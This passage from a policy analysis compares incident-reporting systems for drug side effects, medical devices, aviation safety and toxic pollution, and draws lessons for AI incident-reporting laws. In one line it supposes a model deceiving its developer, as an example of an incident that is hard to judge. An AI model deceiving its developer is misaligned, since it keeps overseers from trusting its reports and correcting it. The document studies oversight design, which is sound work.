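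The reasons people give in surveys are weak evidence of what would change their behaviour, partly because "I had no time" is a more comfortable answer than "I didn't think it mattered". The ranking of reasons also depends on whom researchers ask and which barriers they list. Lack of time came only seventh among the barriers in Salehi, Seyedfatemi and colleagues (2021), *Nurses' Knowledge, Attitudes, and Practice in Relation to Pharmacovigilance*, a review of 23 studies. Lack of knowledge or training came first, and in the median study only 26% of nurses knew about the reporting form. In Korea, reporters and non-reporters complained equally of lack of time, so it can't explain the difference between them, though it may reduce reporting in both groups. Studies that change the burden and count the reports are more informative than surveys.

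### What happened when reporting became easier

In a project called ASTER, Linder and colleagues gave 26 clinicians at two Boston hospitals a tool within the hospitals' electronic record system. When a clinician stopped a patient's drug, the tool prompted the clinician to record whether a side effect was the reason and, if so, how serious it was. It then filled in the patient's other conditions, other drugs, weight and laboratory results, and sent the report to the FDA.

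The 26 clinicians sent 217 reports in about five months, a fifth of them on serious side effects, according to Nextgov's *E-Records Capture Drug Reactions* (2010). Of the 23 who answered a survey, 21 had sent no reports in the previous year. Each report took an average of 53 seconds, according to HospiMedica's *Electronic medical records aid reporting of drug problems*. *MIHARI project, a preceding study of MID-NET*, a Japanese paper on mining hospital records, compares this with 34 minutes for a report by fax. The average clinician sent about eight reports, which took about seven minutes in total with the tool and would have taken nearly five hours by fax.

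This is a striking increase, but the tool did more than save time. It also reminded clinicians about side effects when they stopped a drug, and spared them from finding the form. The study needed a second group that got the reminder but still had to fill in the long form to isolate the effect of time. The sample was also small, and Pfizer sponsored the work.

Weber and colleagues, by contrast, kept the existing reporting system in four Swiss hospitals but did the reporting themselves. Swiss hospitals assign standard diagnostic codes to every stay, and some of these codes indicate that a drug caused the problem. The researchers used those codes to pick out likely admissions from the second half of 2023, read 814 of them, and reported 200 confirmed cases to Swissmedic. In earlier years, the four hospitals together had sent an average of 18 reports a year and never more than 62.

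The team took a median of one minute to check an admission and eight minutes to prepare and send a report. On those figures, the whole task, which hundreds of doctors had mostly left undone, took roughly 40 hours. That is about one week's work for one person, or 12 minutes for each report sent.

The comparison overstates the method's benefit a little, because acute drug poisonings, including those from sedatives and opioids, made up 28% of the cases, and many doctors may not think of a poisoning as a side effect. Many of the other reactions were already familiar, so more reports of this kind may not help a regulator much. But the Swiss result suggests that a 10-minute form doesn't have to prevent reporting if someone is assigned to find cases and fill in the forms.

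A smaller step is to put a link to the form in software that people already use. In Korea, the pharmacists' association connected its reporting system to a billing program that most community pharmacies run. Yu and colleagues say the link simplified reporting, but they didn't test whether it led to more reports.

The case for paying people to report is also uncertain. Fossouo Tagne, Yakob and colleagues (2022), in *Barriers and Facilitators Influencing Real-time and Digital-Based Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, cite an Australian survey in which 65% of pharmacists agreed that payment would encourage them to report, but people who might be paid have a reason to agree. In *Educational intervention to improve physician reporting of adverse drug reactions (ADRs)*, a study of training for doctors who practised complementary medicine, doctors received €15 for every report. The study can't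 show how payment affected reporting because it had no unpaid reports for comparison.

Training is the main alternative to shorter forms, and it has some experimental support. Yu and colleagues cite studies in which education improved reporting, including a 2006 trial by Adolfo Figueiras and colleagues. In this cluster-randomised trial, the researchers assigned whole groups of physicians by chance to receive the training or not, which is a stronger design than that of ASTER or the Swiss hospital study. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2009 review that also found underreporting was closely related to health professionals' knowledge and attitudes. Hohl and colleagues are less impressed, writing that education, incentives and legislation have brought some short-term, local improvements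 but that underreporting has persisted.

The two explanations overlap, because people who don't know the system take longer to use it. Fossouo Tagne and colleagues interviewed 12 Australian pharmacists, who blamed their lack of time partly on their workload and partly on not knowing how to find the forms. Either training or an on-screen reporting button would make filing quicker for them.

Clinicians' behaviour resembles the case of the routine model change in the previous section. Hardly anyone will notice if a doctor doesn't report a rash, so a few minutes of paperwork can be enough to prevent a report. The Swiss figures suggest that a legal duty to report does little to change this if nobody checks whether clinicians comply. Paperwork probably reduces reporting by clinicians, but the evidence doesn't show how much of the increase in Boston came from the time saved.

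### Companies with a legal duty

Companies report far more than individual clinicians do. Australia's regulator received about 18,600 reports of drug harms in 2017. Drug companies sent 54% of them, community pharmacists 6% and general practitioners 3%, according to Fossouo Tagne and colleagues. Companies have staff to file reports and a licence to protect, although some of their reports presumably begin with a doctor or patient who contacted them.

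Device manufacturers in the United States are a closer parallel to AI developers because they must report harms from their own products by a fixed deadline. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined 4.4 million reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. For each report, it compared the date the manufacturer said it had learned of the event with the date the FDA received the report.

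According to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, about 71% of the reports arrived within 30 days, 4.5% took 31 to 180 days, 9.1% took longer, and 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. The "nearly a third" in the headline of Medical Device Network's *Nearly a third of FDA medical device adverse event reports filed late* (2025) includes the reports with missing or invalid dates. Only 13.5% were demonstrably late.

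Two-thirds of the late reports came more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event. A laborious form might delay a report by days, or by weeks if a backlog built up, but it is a poor explanation for delays this long.

| Type of event | Reports | Demonstrably late | Share late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 13,587 | 1,004 | 7.4% |
| Injury | 1,552,268 | 198,051 | 12.8% |
| Malfunction | 2,866,693 | 401,442 | 14.0% |

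Manufacturers' reports of deaths were late less often than their reports of malfunctions. This looks more like a department handling its most urgent cases first than a general effort to hold back the worst news. However, the figure for deaths may be unreliable because, as MedTech Dive notes from the study, reports often classify deaths as injuries or malfunctions. If a company does this knowingly, it is concealing deaths. Reports were also late more often for high-risk devices than for low-risk ones (22.4% against 6.9% of reports with valid dates).

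Three of the 3,028 manufacturers in the data accounted for 54.8% of the late reports. All the manufacturers faced the same deadline and the same basic reporting requirements, so the requirements alone can't explain why some had so many more late reports than others. Part of the reason may be size, since a company that sends more reports has more chances to be late. The average manufacturer was late with 23.4% of its reports, which is higher than the share of all reports that were late. This suggests that many companies with few reports were often late too.

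Becton Dickinson, one of the companies with the most late reports, told MedTech Dive that after an inspection in March 2020, it reviewed 2 million service records dating from 2018 and reported the events it found there. The company said these were not customer complaints that it had delayed passing on. If that is right, the original problem was closer to a failure to look than to concealment, and an inspection corrected it. It also means that a company can look worse in these statistics for searching its old records than if it had left them alone.

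The study can't measure concealment directly, because the database contains only events that manufacturers eventually reported. Everhart and colleagues couldn't determine why reports were late. Healthcare Purchasing News' *About One Third of Medical Device Adverse Events* (2025) relays the paper's suggestions that manufacturers may have knowingly withheld reports or needed time to verify the events. The researchers propose more enforcement, including warning letters and a public list of late reporters. They reason that the deadline must be feasible because most reports already arrive on time, and that weak enforcement may lead companies to think the FDA will tolerate delay.

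In 2021, Philips recalled more than 15 million sleep apnoea machines and ventilators because the foam inside them was breaking down. According to MedTech Dive, journalists at ProPublica and the *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* found that the company had thousands of reports of harm before it alerted the FDA. A recall of that size threatens a company far more than the paperwork does, though this doesn't establish Philips's motive.

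### From clinicians to AI developers

Paperwork should matter much less to a large AI developer than to a doctor. A doctor gives up time with patients to fill in a form and gains almost nothing from it, while a company can pay someone to do the work. The hypothetical incident report in the first section cost $42,000, which is less than 0.01% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large frontier developer.

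But the company's lawyers can report only what reaches them, and the first person to notice a problem may be in much the same position as the Canadian pharmacists. An engineer who finds a gap in the logs is busy with other work and unsure what the gap means. One of the Jordanian pharmacists whom Suleiman interviewed said that supervisors never mentioned side-effect reports and cared only about sales goals. An engineer whose manager cares only about the release date could reasonably conclude that reporting problems doesn't matter. If raising the matter internally means completing a long form, the company may fail to report an incident even though nobody decided to hide it. Software like the Boston tool could make this step easier by detecting the gap, showing the engineer a short question and attaching the relevant logs.

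The uncertainty that Hohl and colleagues observed also applies to AI incidents. Deciding within three days whether a model deceived its developer may be as hard as deciding whether naproxen caused an ulcer, so allowing developers to correct their reports, as California's rules do, is probably more useful than removing fields from the form.

Device manufacturers are an imperfect comparison for frontier AI developers because they handle so many reports that they need permanent departments for them. A frontier developer may go a year without a critical safety incident and then have to argue in detail about whether an event meets the definition. Its change reports are likely to be more frequent and less contentious, and the evidence from clinicians applies best to those. That evidence also applies to smaller frontier developers, which may have no compliance department.

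## Does fear of punishment reduce the reporting of accidents and near misses?

Aviation offers better evidence than drug safety on whether fear of punishment reduces reporting. A doctor who reports a patient's rash has little to fear from the regulator, but a pilot who reports flying at the wrong altitude is admitting to breaking the rules, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can fine the pilot or suspend their licence. Over the past sixty years, the FAA has also granted, withdrawn and narrowed protection for people who report such mistakes.

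The present American system for reporting aviation safety problems followed a crash that an earlier report might have prevented. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance, descended too early on the approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountaintop. That airline warned its own pilots but had no way to share the details with pilots at other airlines.

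### How a pilot reports a mistake

The FAA opened a reporting programme in spring 1975 and promised to waive punishment for most people who used it, but few did. Pilots and controllers were wary of confessing to the agency that could discipline them, as Reynard explains in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to collect the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System began work in April 1976, and the number of reports rose about tenfold (Eisenbraun, *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, 1980).

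Eisenbraun takes this as support for immunity, but the FAA had already been offering immunity for a year. The bigger change was that reports now went to NASA instead of the FAA. Pilots' and controllers' organisations had also agreed to recommend the new system to their members, so NASA's independence can't be the only explanation.

The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how NASA handles safety reports, which anyone involved in American aviation can submit. Staff first screen each report. If it describes a crime or an accident, they send it, with names attached, to the Department of Justice or the National Transportation Safety Board, and to the FAA. For any other report, an analyst may telephone the reporter with questions. NASA then detaches the strip that identifies the reporter, stamps it with the time and returns it to the reporter without keeping a copy. It also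 deletes anything else that could identify the people involved.

The strip serves as a receipt. NASA can no longer say who filed the report, but the reporter can prove having filed it.

Reynard, who directed the system, distinguishes two kinds of protection. Under "use immunity", the FAA can't use the report as evidence against anyone, unless it concerns a crime or an accident. "Transactional immunity" spares the reporter a penalty in exchange for the report. It matters when the FAA learns about the mistake in some other way, for example from a controller who was watching the radar. The FAA may still record a violation, but it won't impose a fine or suspension if four conditions hold:

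- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person can prove having sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

Reynard thinks that a system like this might succeed without the waiver of penalties, but not without use immunity.

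These rules give pilots a different incentive from the one described earlier for companies. A company that reports an incident to a regulator brings the consequences on itself, while a pilot who reports an ordinary mistake to NASA does not, and also gains some protection from penalties if the FAA finds out independently. Suppose that a suspension would cost the pilot $20,000 in lost pay and that there is a 5% chance the FAA learns of the mistake. Spending half an hour writing the report is then worth $1,000 to the pilot.

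A pilot whose mistake nobody saw gains almost nothing from the waiver, so it should work best for mistakes that somebody else might report. To learn about the others, NASA depends on people wanting to help, and it encourages them by sending each reporter a thank-you letter and a copy of its safety newsletter. Reynard warns that most people will stop reporting if they see no results.

EU Regulation 376/2014 makes reporting compulsory and protects the reporter. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others must report listed types of occurrence within 72 hours. Employers may not penalise staff on the basis of these reports. Subject to national criminal law, governments may not take action over an unintentional breach that they know about only because someone reported it. The protection doesn't cover wilful misconduct or a severe disregard of an obvious risk. Reynard would probably have doubts about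 compulsory reporting, having argued that mandatory systems may collect more reports but shallower ones, because people fill in the blanks and worry about how officials will use the answers.

### Withdrawing immunity

The best-known American case of lost protection predates the NASA system. The FAA believed that many near midair collisions before 1968 went unreported because the people involved feared enforcement. In 1968 it ran a one-year study and promised not to punish anyone involved in a reported near miss. The FAA's *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1969) extended this promise to the end of 1971, and its *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972) announced that the promise had ended.

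Eisenbraun writes that reports then "fell dramatically", until there were too few to be useful and the FAA abandoned the programme. Eisenbraun says the immunity ended after about a year, but the FAA's own circulars show that it lasted four years. The evidence for the fall in reports is weaker than it sounds, because Eisenbraun gives no counts and relies on testimony from a 1979 congressional hearing where most of the witnesses were defending immunity.

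Still, paperwork is unlikely to explain the fall in reports, because it became lighter. While immunity lasted, the FAA asked for a radio call followed by a written report on a 26-item form. In 1972 it cancelled the form and asked for a single report by radio, by telephone or at a local office. The number of near misses is also unlikely to have collapsed just as the immunity ended. Most of the fall therefore probably came from people choosing not to report real near misses.

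The FAA ended another protection besides immunity. It had offered to keep names from the public on request, but its 1972 instructions did not include this offer. Some pilots may have worried more about publicity than about a fine.

### Does immunity shelter negligence?

In March 1979 Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, proposed that the agency stop waiving penalties for people who reported to NASA. Reports would stay anonymous, but the FAA could punish any violation it learned about from other sources. Bond objected that a violator could escape punishment for an offence "committed in full public view" by filing a form. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation.

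Bond also cited enforcement figures for 1976 and 1977. The FAA completed 324 actions against airline pilots and had to drop another 116, about a quarter of the total, because of the waiver. Enforcement against airlines and their staff fell by 22% over the period, although traffic grew.

Defenders of the system answered that the FAA had caused much of this damage itself. The original rules gave the agency 45 days to ask NASA whether anybody had reported an incident. Congressman John Burton found that about 28% of the halted actions had failed because the FAA missed this deadline, and that another 40% involved faults in the FAA's equipment or procedures. If both shares apply to Bond's 116 cases, about 37 cases over two years involved neither problem.

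John Winant, who chaired the system's advisory committee, gave a similar account. Of roughly 3,300 enquiries that the FAA sent to NASA, only 175 matched a report. In 21 of those, the waiver didn't apply because the case involved a deliberate act or something else the waiver excluded, but FAA staff seemed not to have realised this.

Bond also argued that the reports were not much use. The FAA's regional directors all said they had learned nothing significant from the system, and much of its information was unverified and nearly a year old. The advisory committee, which was far more favourable, conceded that the system had not yet caused significant changes in how American aviation organisations worked.

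The reports did have some practical results, though. One pilot, flying to Las Vegas on a moonless night, accepted a controller's suggestion to descend to 3,500 feet. The pilot asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before learning that it was 4,800 feet. This was the second such report, and after NASA passed the information on, the FAA changed its procedures there. Punishing either pilot would not have corrected the instructions given to later pilots.

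The two sides compromised, and the new rules took effect in July 1979. Before then, a single report protected everyone involved in an incident, and the FAA stopped investigating once it learned that a report existed. Under the new rules, the FAA continued its investigation, each person seeking the waiver had to prove they had filed a report, and anyone with an earlier violation was ineligible. That last rule was later narrowed to violations within the previous five years, which remains the limit today.

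The limits on aviation's waiver address the charge that it shelters negligence. The waiver excludes crimes, accidents, deliberate violations and incompetence, and it is hard to use repeatedly. Excluding accidents probably loses few reports, since a crashed aircraft is difficult to hide. Excluding deliberate acts stops a pilot from planning a violation and filing a form afterwards. A pilot who isn't sure whether the FAA would call a mistake inadvertent can still report safely, because the FAA can't use the report itself.

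Some negligent people presumably still escape punishment, because carelessness is usually inadvertent. The case for accepting this depends on how much the FAA learns in return. Reynard says there was general agreement that keeping the broader waiver would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting system.

The system survived the narrowing of the waiver. It received about 400 reports a month when it began and 8,841 a month in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. This suggests that limited protection can be enough, although the growth has other causes too. For example, airlines and other organisations can now send NASA copies of their internal reports directly, so their staff don't have to write a second one.

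### When a computer reports the error

In the early 1980s the FAA found another way around fear, which was to record some errors automatically instead of relying on people to report them. Controllers guiding aircraft between airports had to keep them five miles apart, and the FAA installed a program that recorded every breach. Controllers called it the "snitch patch". Those working near airports had no such program and continued to report their own errors, so the two groups can be roughly compared. The figures come from *Incident Data and Aviation Safety* (Oster and Zorn, 1989).

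| Year | Errors between airports (automatic detection) | Errors near airports (controllers' own reports) |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 164 | 188 |
| 1983 | 429 | 292 |
| 1984 | 1,497 | 388 |
| 1985 | 992 | 409 |
| 1986 | 808 | 395 |
| 1987 | 820 | 401 |

If errors between airports had grown only as fast as errors near airports, there would have been about 570 in 1984. The other 930 or so recorded that year are a rough estimate of how many breaches would have gone unreported without the program, but errors between airports were already rising faster in 1983, which Oster and Zorn attribute partly to greater attention to the problem.

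Oster and Zorn concluded from the FAA's severity figures and from talking to controllers that the initial surge in recorded errors consisted mainly of minor ones. Those figures begin only in 1985, when the FAA classed 85% of the errors between airports as minor and 3 of the 992 as major. Controllers also had trouble telling whether aircraft were slightly more or slightly less than five miles apart. Many errors could therefore have gone unreported because controllers didn't notice them or thought them too small to matter. Fear may also have contributed, since minor errors are the easiest to hide, but the figures don't show how much each reason contributed.

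The program also led controllers to keep aircraft much further apart than the rules required. Recorded errors fell in 1985 and again in 1986, when the FAA gave controllers software that drew a five-mile ring around each aircraft. So the 1984 increase was mostly due to a change in reporting, but at least some of the later fall was because fewer errors happened.

Bellamy (2013) reports that the number of recorded cases of aircraft flying too close together doubled to 4,394 in 2012. The FAA attributed the increase to a new system that recorded every breach automatically, whereas it had previously relied on reports from controllers and pilots. If the true number stayed the same, people had been reporting only about half of the cases.

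Automatic detection works well for the distance between two aircraft because a computer can measure it, but it can't show why a pilot misheard an instruction. A pilot who expects punishment has little reason to explain the mistake.

### What a rising count means

NASA now receives more than 10,000 reports in a typical month. When reports surged in 2023, it called the increase a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect 'Healthy Safety Culture'*. The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs a reporting programme for charter operators, received fewer reports in 2025 than the year before, but it also found this encouraging and credited its members' safety improvements. Both interpretations may be right, but if a rise and a fall can each be good news, we can learn very little from the total alone.

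Earlier in the year, the Air Charter Safety Foundation had warned that the decline might mean only that fewer employees were taking part (AIN, 2025). In its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, the foundation promised to watch for "Reporting Fatigue", which has more to do with effort than with fear.

Totals can also rise without more events or greater honesty. Since 1979, everyone who wants protection has had to file a separate report, so one mistake in a cockpit can lead to two reports. The charter programme received 2,079 reports about 1,458 events in 2025. Public attention can also raise totals. Recorded violations by pilots rose from 1,783 in 1985 to 3,521 in 1987, and Oster and Zorn suspect that part of the increase came from controllers' greater awareness after two aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in August 1986.

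The content of reports is better evidence of honesty than their number. Reynard found human errors, often the reporter's own, in more than 70% of the 297,000 reports NASA's reporting system received in its first 19 years. NASA's James Kramer told Congress in 1979 that people used the system to describe mistakes they wouldn't tell anyone else about.

A later programme for air traffic controllers also seems to have improved the content of reports. Rosenkrans (2012) reports in *Partners and Programs* that controllers sent far more voluntary reports under the programme than before, and NASA's staff found them more candid and detailed. However, these are judgements by people who run reporting systems, and NASA does not check whether the reports it receives are true (NASA, *ASRS Database Online*).

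The fear that immunity would produce a flood of trivial reports has some basis, since the airline did hand out blank forms. But according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, 1,407 of the 1,464 reports from the system's first three months contained information relevant to air safety, though "relevant" is a low bar. Reynard argues more convincingly that the staff can't tell which reports are trivial when they arrive, because several unimportant ones may together reveal a serious problem. The first Las Vegas report could have looked like one pilot's misunderstanding until the second arrived.

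### Workplaces and hospitals

Outside aviation, the person who decides whether to report often fears somebody other than the government. American employers must log work injuries and, since 2015, must also tell the federal workplace safety agency within 24 hours if an injury leads to a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye. Employers have reason to fear reporting because it can lead to an inspection, but the injured worker may have more immediate worries.

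Some employers pay bonuses for low injury counts. If each member of a ten-person crew would receive $500 for a month without a recorded injury, a worker who reports a sprained wrist costs the crew $5,000. The worker has broken no rule, so a government promise of immunity wouldn't remove this reason to stay quiet.

Insurance for work injuries, however, raises the probability that concealment will be discovered, without requiring anyone to confess. Workers who want it to pay for their treatment have to make a claim, which creates a record outside the employer's log. Inspectors or researchers can compare the two. A claim with no matching log entry doesn't prove concealment, since the rules for logs and insurance differ and people make clerical mistakes, but it identifies a case to investigate.

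In hospitals and clinics, fear probably matters most when somebody's mistake causes the harm. Fear probably doesn't explain the Canadian clinicians' silence, but some of the Swiss doctors and pharmacists said they would report a side effect caused by a medication error only anonymously, or not at all. Immunity might persuade some of them to report, but it wouldn't help when doctors mistake a harm for the natural course of an illness, because nobody knows there is anything to report.

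### Protecting organisations

NASA's system mainly protects individuals, while AI incident-reporting laws place the duty to report on companies. In October 2026 the FAA issued an order that protects organisations. Safety information they volunteer through the US Aviation Safety Team, a partnership between government and industry, will generally be exempt from public records requests, according to Ryan (2026) in *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*. The FAA reasoned that organisations might otherwise withhold sensitive information for fear that it would become public. The order doesn't cover possible crimes, intentional falsification, reckless conduct or substance abuse, and the FAA may still publish findings in anonymous or combined form.

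The order is too recent to show whether organisations will share more. It also deals with publicity, whereas the waiver for pilots deals with penalties. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) looks to aviation reporting for lessons about governing AI, but extending the pilots' waiver to companies would be harder. A pilot at the wrong altitude has usually made a slip, while a company's failure may result from a decision that several managers discussed and approved. Aviation's waiver excludes deliberate violations, so a similar rule would not protect a company in that position.

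## What do polluters do when disclosure becomes costly?

Factories that report their own pollution resemble AI developers more closely than pilots do, because the reporter is a company and its pollution usually results from managers' deliberate decisions. Researchers can sometimes compare a factory's reports with readings from air monitors or satellites, so they can look for false reports as well as missing ones.

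### The Toxics Release Inventory

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed about 4,000 people. A month later Americans learned that the same chemical had leaked at least 28 times from a similar plant in Institute, West Virginia. Congress responded in 1986 with a law that requires industrial facilities to report their toxic chemical releases every year. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes the figures in a database called the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI).

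A facility must report if it belongs to a covered industry, has at least ten full-time employees and handles enough of a listed chemical. For most chemicals, the threshold is 25,000 pounds a year if the facility manufactures or processes the chemical, and 10,000 pounds if it uses the chemical in another way. For each chemical above the threshold, the facility normally completes Form R, reporting how much it released to air, water and land, how much it sent elsewhere, and how much it recycled or treated. In 2005, 23,461 facilities filed nearly 90,000 forms, according to *Toxic Chemical Releases* (2007), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

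A high figure in the inventory can harm a facility even though the inventory doesn't limit releases. Campaigners use the data to publish lists of the worst polluters, some states base fees on it, and the tax authorities use it to find companies that owe a tax on ozone-depleting chemicals. A facility can avoid these consequences by polluting less, but it can also drop out of the inventory or report a false figure.

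### Dropping below the threshold

The threshold depends on how much of a chemical a facility handles, not on how much it releases. Suppose a factory uses 10,400 pounds of a solvent one year and releases 3,000 pounds of it. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds and releases 2,850. It no longer has to file, so the inventory's total drops by 3,000 pounds, although the factory's releases fell by only 150.

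Researchers using the national data can't tell this factory from one that gave up the solvent. Massachusetts has better records because it also makes facilities report how much of each chemical they use. When a facility stops reporting a chemical, the state asks why on its form, but answering is optional. In the 1990s, facilities answered in about a third of cases, and in two-thirds of those answers they said they still used the chemical, but in amounts below the threshold.

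Bennear (2008), in *What do we really know*, used the Massachusetts data to estimate how much this distorts the inventory. Up to 40% of the state's reported decline in toxic releases may have come from facilities that no longer had to report because of the thresholds. The thresholds may also cause up to 45% of facilities to be placed in the wrong quartile when they are ranked by reported releases.

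The 40% is an upper limit. It is based on the assumption that a facility that falls below the threshold keeps releasing as much each year as it last reported, even though it now uses less of the chemical and may later stop using it. The estimate also includes facilities that cut their use for ordinary business reasons, such as losing a customer, so it doesn't show how many did so to avoid filing.

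A facility that did so broke no law, and its neighbours may even have benefited slightly, but the public record became less accurate without anyone having to lie. The state AI laws could have the same problem because their duties begin at 10^26 computing operations, a threshold based on the computation used to train a model rather than the danger it poses. A company that keeps all its models just below that threshold owes no reports under these laws, however its models behave.

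Lower reporting thresholds make avoidance harder. The EPA reduced the threshold to 10 pounds for mercury in 2000 and to 100 pounds for lead in 2001. But lower thresholds also require smaller users to file the form, which is a heavier burden for them.

Some facilities stay out of the inventory by not filing the required reports. Minnesota officials who searched for companies that hadn't reported found many, but these tended to be small polluters whose releases barely changed the totals. A high rate of underreporting can therefore matter less than it seems if the missing releases are mostly small.

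### What happened when the EPA allowed a shorter form

Since 1995 the EPA has let facilities file a two-page document, Form A, for chemicals they handle in smaller amounts. Form A names the facility and the chemical but gives no quantities. At first, a facility could use it only if its releases and other waste of that chemical came to no more than 500 pounds a year.

In December 2006, under pressure from the White House budget office to reduce paperwork, the EPA relaxed this limit. A facility could now use Form A for a chemical if it released no more than 2,000 pounds of it and its total waste of that chemical, including releases, was no more than 5,000 pounds. The EPA also allowed the short form for some persistent chemicals that build up in the body, such as lead and mercury, if the facility released none of the chemical and managed no more than 500 pounds of it as waste.

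The EPA expected the change to save industry about $6 million a year and 3% of the time that facilities spent on the inventory. The savings would have averaged about $900 a year for each of the 6,620 facilities that could switch at least one report.

GAO thought even this estimate was probably too high. For ordinary chemicals, the budget office had raised the EPA's estimate of the time needed for a long form from 14.5 hours to 25.2. It relied on a survey of 18 facilities, although all the data collected since 1998 gave an average of 12.5 hours. An EPA memorandum criticized the budget office as "outcome-oriented". A later estimate of the time needed for each item on the form implied that the rule would save about a quarter less than the official figure.

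A shorter form saves little because most of the work comes before anyone fills it in. A facility has to calculate its releases to find out whether it qualifies for Form A, and by then it has many of the numbers that Form R requires. Under the old limit, facilities used the short form for only 54% of the reports that seemed eligible. Some chose the long form to publicise their efforts to prevent pollution, and others found it useful for keeping track of their materials. (Some of the other 46% may not have been eligible, because Form A is closed to facilities that handle more than a million pounds of the chemical, and the EPA couldn't tell which ones did.)

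The EPA argued that the public would lose very little because the new limits affected only 0.14% of the pounds released nationwide. GAO looked at the local effects and found that 22,200 detailed reports, or 28% of the total, could become short ones, and that 3,565 facilities would no longer have to publish any quantities. Residents of 64 counties could lose all the detailed figures on local releases. One fuel storage terminal in Los Angeles County had reported releasing 13 chemicals into the air, including benzene. It could have used the short form for all of them because it released less than 2,000 pounds of each.

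GAO's figure of 28% is the largest possible loss, and the actual loss was probably much smaller. About 10,500 of the 22,200 reports had already qualified for the short form before 2006, but facilities had used the long form anyway. If facilities had used the short form for 54% of the 11,700 newly eligible reports, the public would have lost about 6,300 detailed reports, or 8%. That still seems a poor trade for savings of at most $6 million a year. According to GAO, the EPA had already saved facilities about twice as much, without losing any information, by giving them software that guided them through the rules and helped them complete the forms.

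Congress used a spending act in March 2009 to reverse the change, and EPA restored the old limits from 27 April. The relaxed limits therefore applied to two annual rounds of reports, due in July 2007 and July 2008.

The EPA made reporting easier and then harder again within three years. Researchers could have used these changes to test whether lighter paperwork makes companies more honest, but nobody seems to have done so. GAO finished its work in the rule's first year and estimated what the rule allowed facilities to do rather than measuring what they did.

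A test would also have been difficult, because a facility that switches to Form A no longer reports a quantity that researchers can compare with other measurements. Researchers could have looked for facilities that began filing only once they could use the short form, but saving about $900 a year probably wouldn't have persuaded many companies to start filing.

### Filing fees and penalties

Some states charge facilities a fee for filing a TRI report, and some penalise those that don't file. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* (Bui, 2011) followed 7,157 manufacturing facilities from 1988 to 2003 to see how these policies affected the releases that facilities reported.

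Bui found that reported releases tended to rise under state fees, which make reporting more expensive. If filing costs caused dishonesty, we might expect reported releases to fall. The increase may reflect more complete reporting rather than more pollution, perhaps because states that charge fees can monitor facilities better. However, Bui's main sample contains only facilities that reported every year, so it can't show whether fees led others to stop filing.

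Penalties for not reporting mostly had no effect, except for substances that regulators could easily monitor. Facilities reported lower releases of those substances once a state had penalties. This is roughly what the inequality in the second section predicts, since even a large fine is little threat if officials cannot check a report. The lower numbers probably reflect less pollution, because a false figure for an easily monitored substance would have been risky.

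Bui found that the state programmes most successful at reducing releases were those offering free technical help and education. These programmes make it cheaper for a company to cut its pollution, so it has less to hide.

### Do the reports match the air?

*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions that plants reported to the Toxics Release Inventory with readings from the EPA's pollution monitors. Plants reported large falls in emissions that didn't always appear in the monitor readings.

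False reporting could explain why reported pollution falls faster than monitored pollution, but there are innocent explanations too. Monitors pick up pollution from many sources, including some that don't have to report. Plants that fall below the reporting threshold also disappear from the reported totals while continuing to pollute, so those totals can fall much faster than pollution even if every report is accurate.

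Marchi and Hamilton also examined the first digits of the reported figures. In many sets of real measurements, about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9, a pattern known as Benford's law. If the monitors' readings roughly follow this pattern and the plants' reports don't, the reports may be inaccurate. This check is easy to run, but it can't distinguish an invented number from a careless estimate.

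Companies sometimes make reporting mistakes that hurt them. ProPublica journalists found TRI data showing dangerous emissions that seemed to call for an investigation, then discovered that the data were wrong. A company has no obvious reason to exaggerate its pollution, so these were presumably errors. A report that is too low might therefore be an error too.

Each summer the EPA checks some reports itself by contacting facilities, including those that reported unusually large changes. This could catch a company that suddenly halves its reported emissions, but it is less likely to catch one that has reported the same false figure for years.

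A study of Chinese power plants provides stronger evidence of false data. In July 2014 China tightened its limits on sulphur dioxide from existing coal-fired plants. The limit fell from 400 milligrams per cubic metre of chimney gas to 200 in most areas and to 50 in the most polluted and populous ones, called key regions. Sensors in the chimneys measured sulphur dioxide every hour, and plants had to upload the readings to a public website.

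*Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared these readings with satellite measurements. It used 35 plants that each had at least half of the power-generating capacity within 35 kilometres, to limit the influence of other power stations on the satellite data.

| Area | New limit (mg per cubic metre) | Fall in plants' readings | Fall in satellite measurements |
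|---|---|---|---|
| Other regions | 200 | 33% | 21% |
| Key regions | 50 | 51% | None |

(The study calculates these falls in logarithms, which exaggerate large changes. The 51% corresponds to an ordinary fall of about 40%.)

The satellite measures all the sulphur dioxide in a column of air, so its figures shouldn't match the chimney readings exactly. In the areas with the looser limit, both the satellite and the chimney readings still showed a clear fall. In the key regions, the plants reported an even larger fall, but the satellite detected none.

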